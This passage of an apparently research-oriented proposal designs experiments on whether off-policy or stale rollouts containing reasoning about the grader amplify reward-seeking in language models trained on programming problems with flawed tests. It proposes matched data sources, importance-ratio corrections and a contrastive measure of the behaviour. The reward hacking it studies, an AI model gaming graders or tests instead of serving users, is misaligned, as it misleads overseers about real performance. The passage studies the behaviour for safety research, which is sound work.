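A suitable experiment could borrow from the tandem studies of Atari agents. One copy of a language model would train on-policy on programming problems, some of them with wrong tests, and the researchers would save its rollouts. Other copies would start from the same weights and face the same problems and grader, but learn from different data. One might use rollouts 32 updates old, another might use rollouts from a frozen copy of the starting model, and a third might use rollouts from an unrelated model. Each of these copies would train once with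 importance ratios and once without.

The main difficulty is that these sources would also differ in content. An unrelated model might reason about graders twice as often, and that alone could explain any difference in the result. The researchers would therefore have to select rollouts so that each batch matched the on-policy run in success rate and in how often the reasoning mentions the grader. In separate runs, they could keep the source fixed and vary the share of grader reasoning, for example 0%, 1% and 50%. Repeating some runs with the reasoning deleted would test whether the recorded actions are enough by themselves.

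Reward-seeking may be too rare at the start for a short experiment to strengthen it. *Physics of RL* proposes first making it more common by fine-tuning, which would also let researchers test whether the starting level matters as much as the toy model implies.

The contrastive method could then measure reward-seeking in each trained model. Testing only the contrast between the grader and users, on three matters of style with two directions each, would take six fine-tuned copies of each trained model. The models compared should earn the same reward on the programming problems, because models will learn faster from some kinds of data than others and reward-seeking may increase with ability.

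If the results matched the toy model, the share of grader reasoning in the data would have a large effect in the uncorrected runs, even on tasks where that reasoning lowered the reward. With importance ratios, the gaps would stay close to the on-policy result, except where the data contained no grader reasoning. A difference between old rollouts and fresh ones with the same contents would be harder to explain. It would mean the mismatch between the two policies affects reward-seeking independently of the data's contents, perhaps through the drift that stale data causes in language models.
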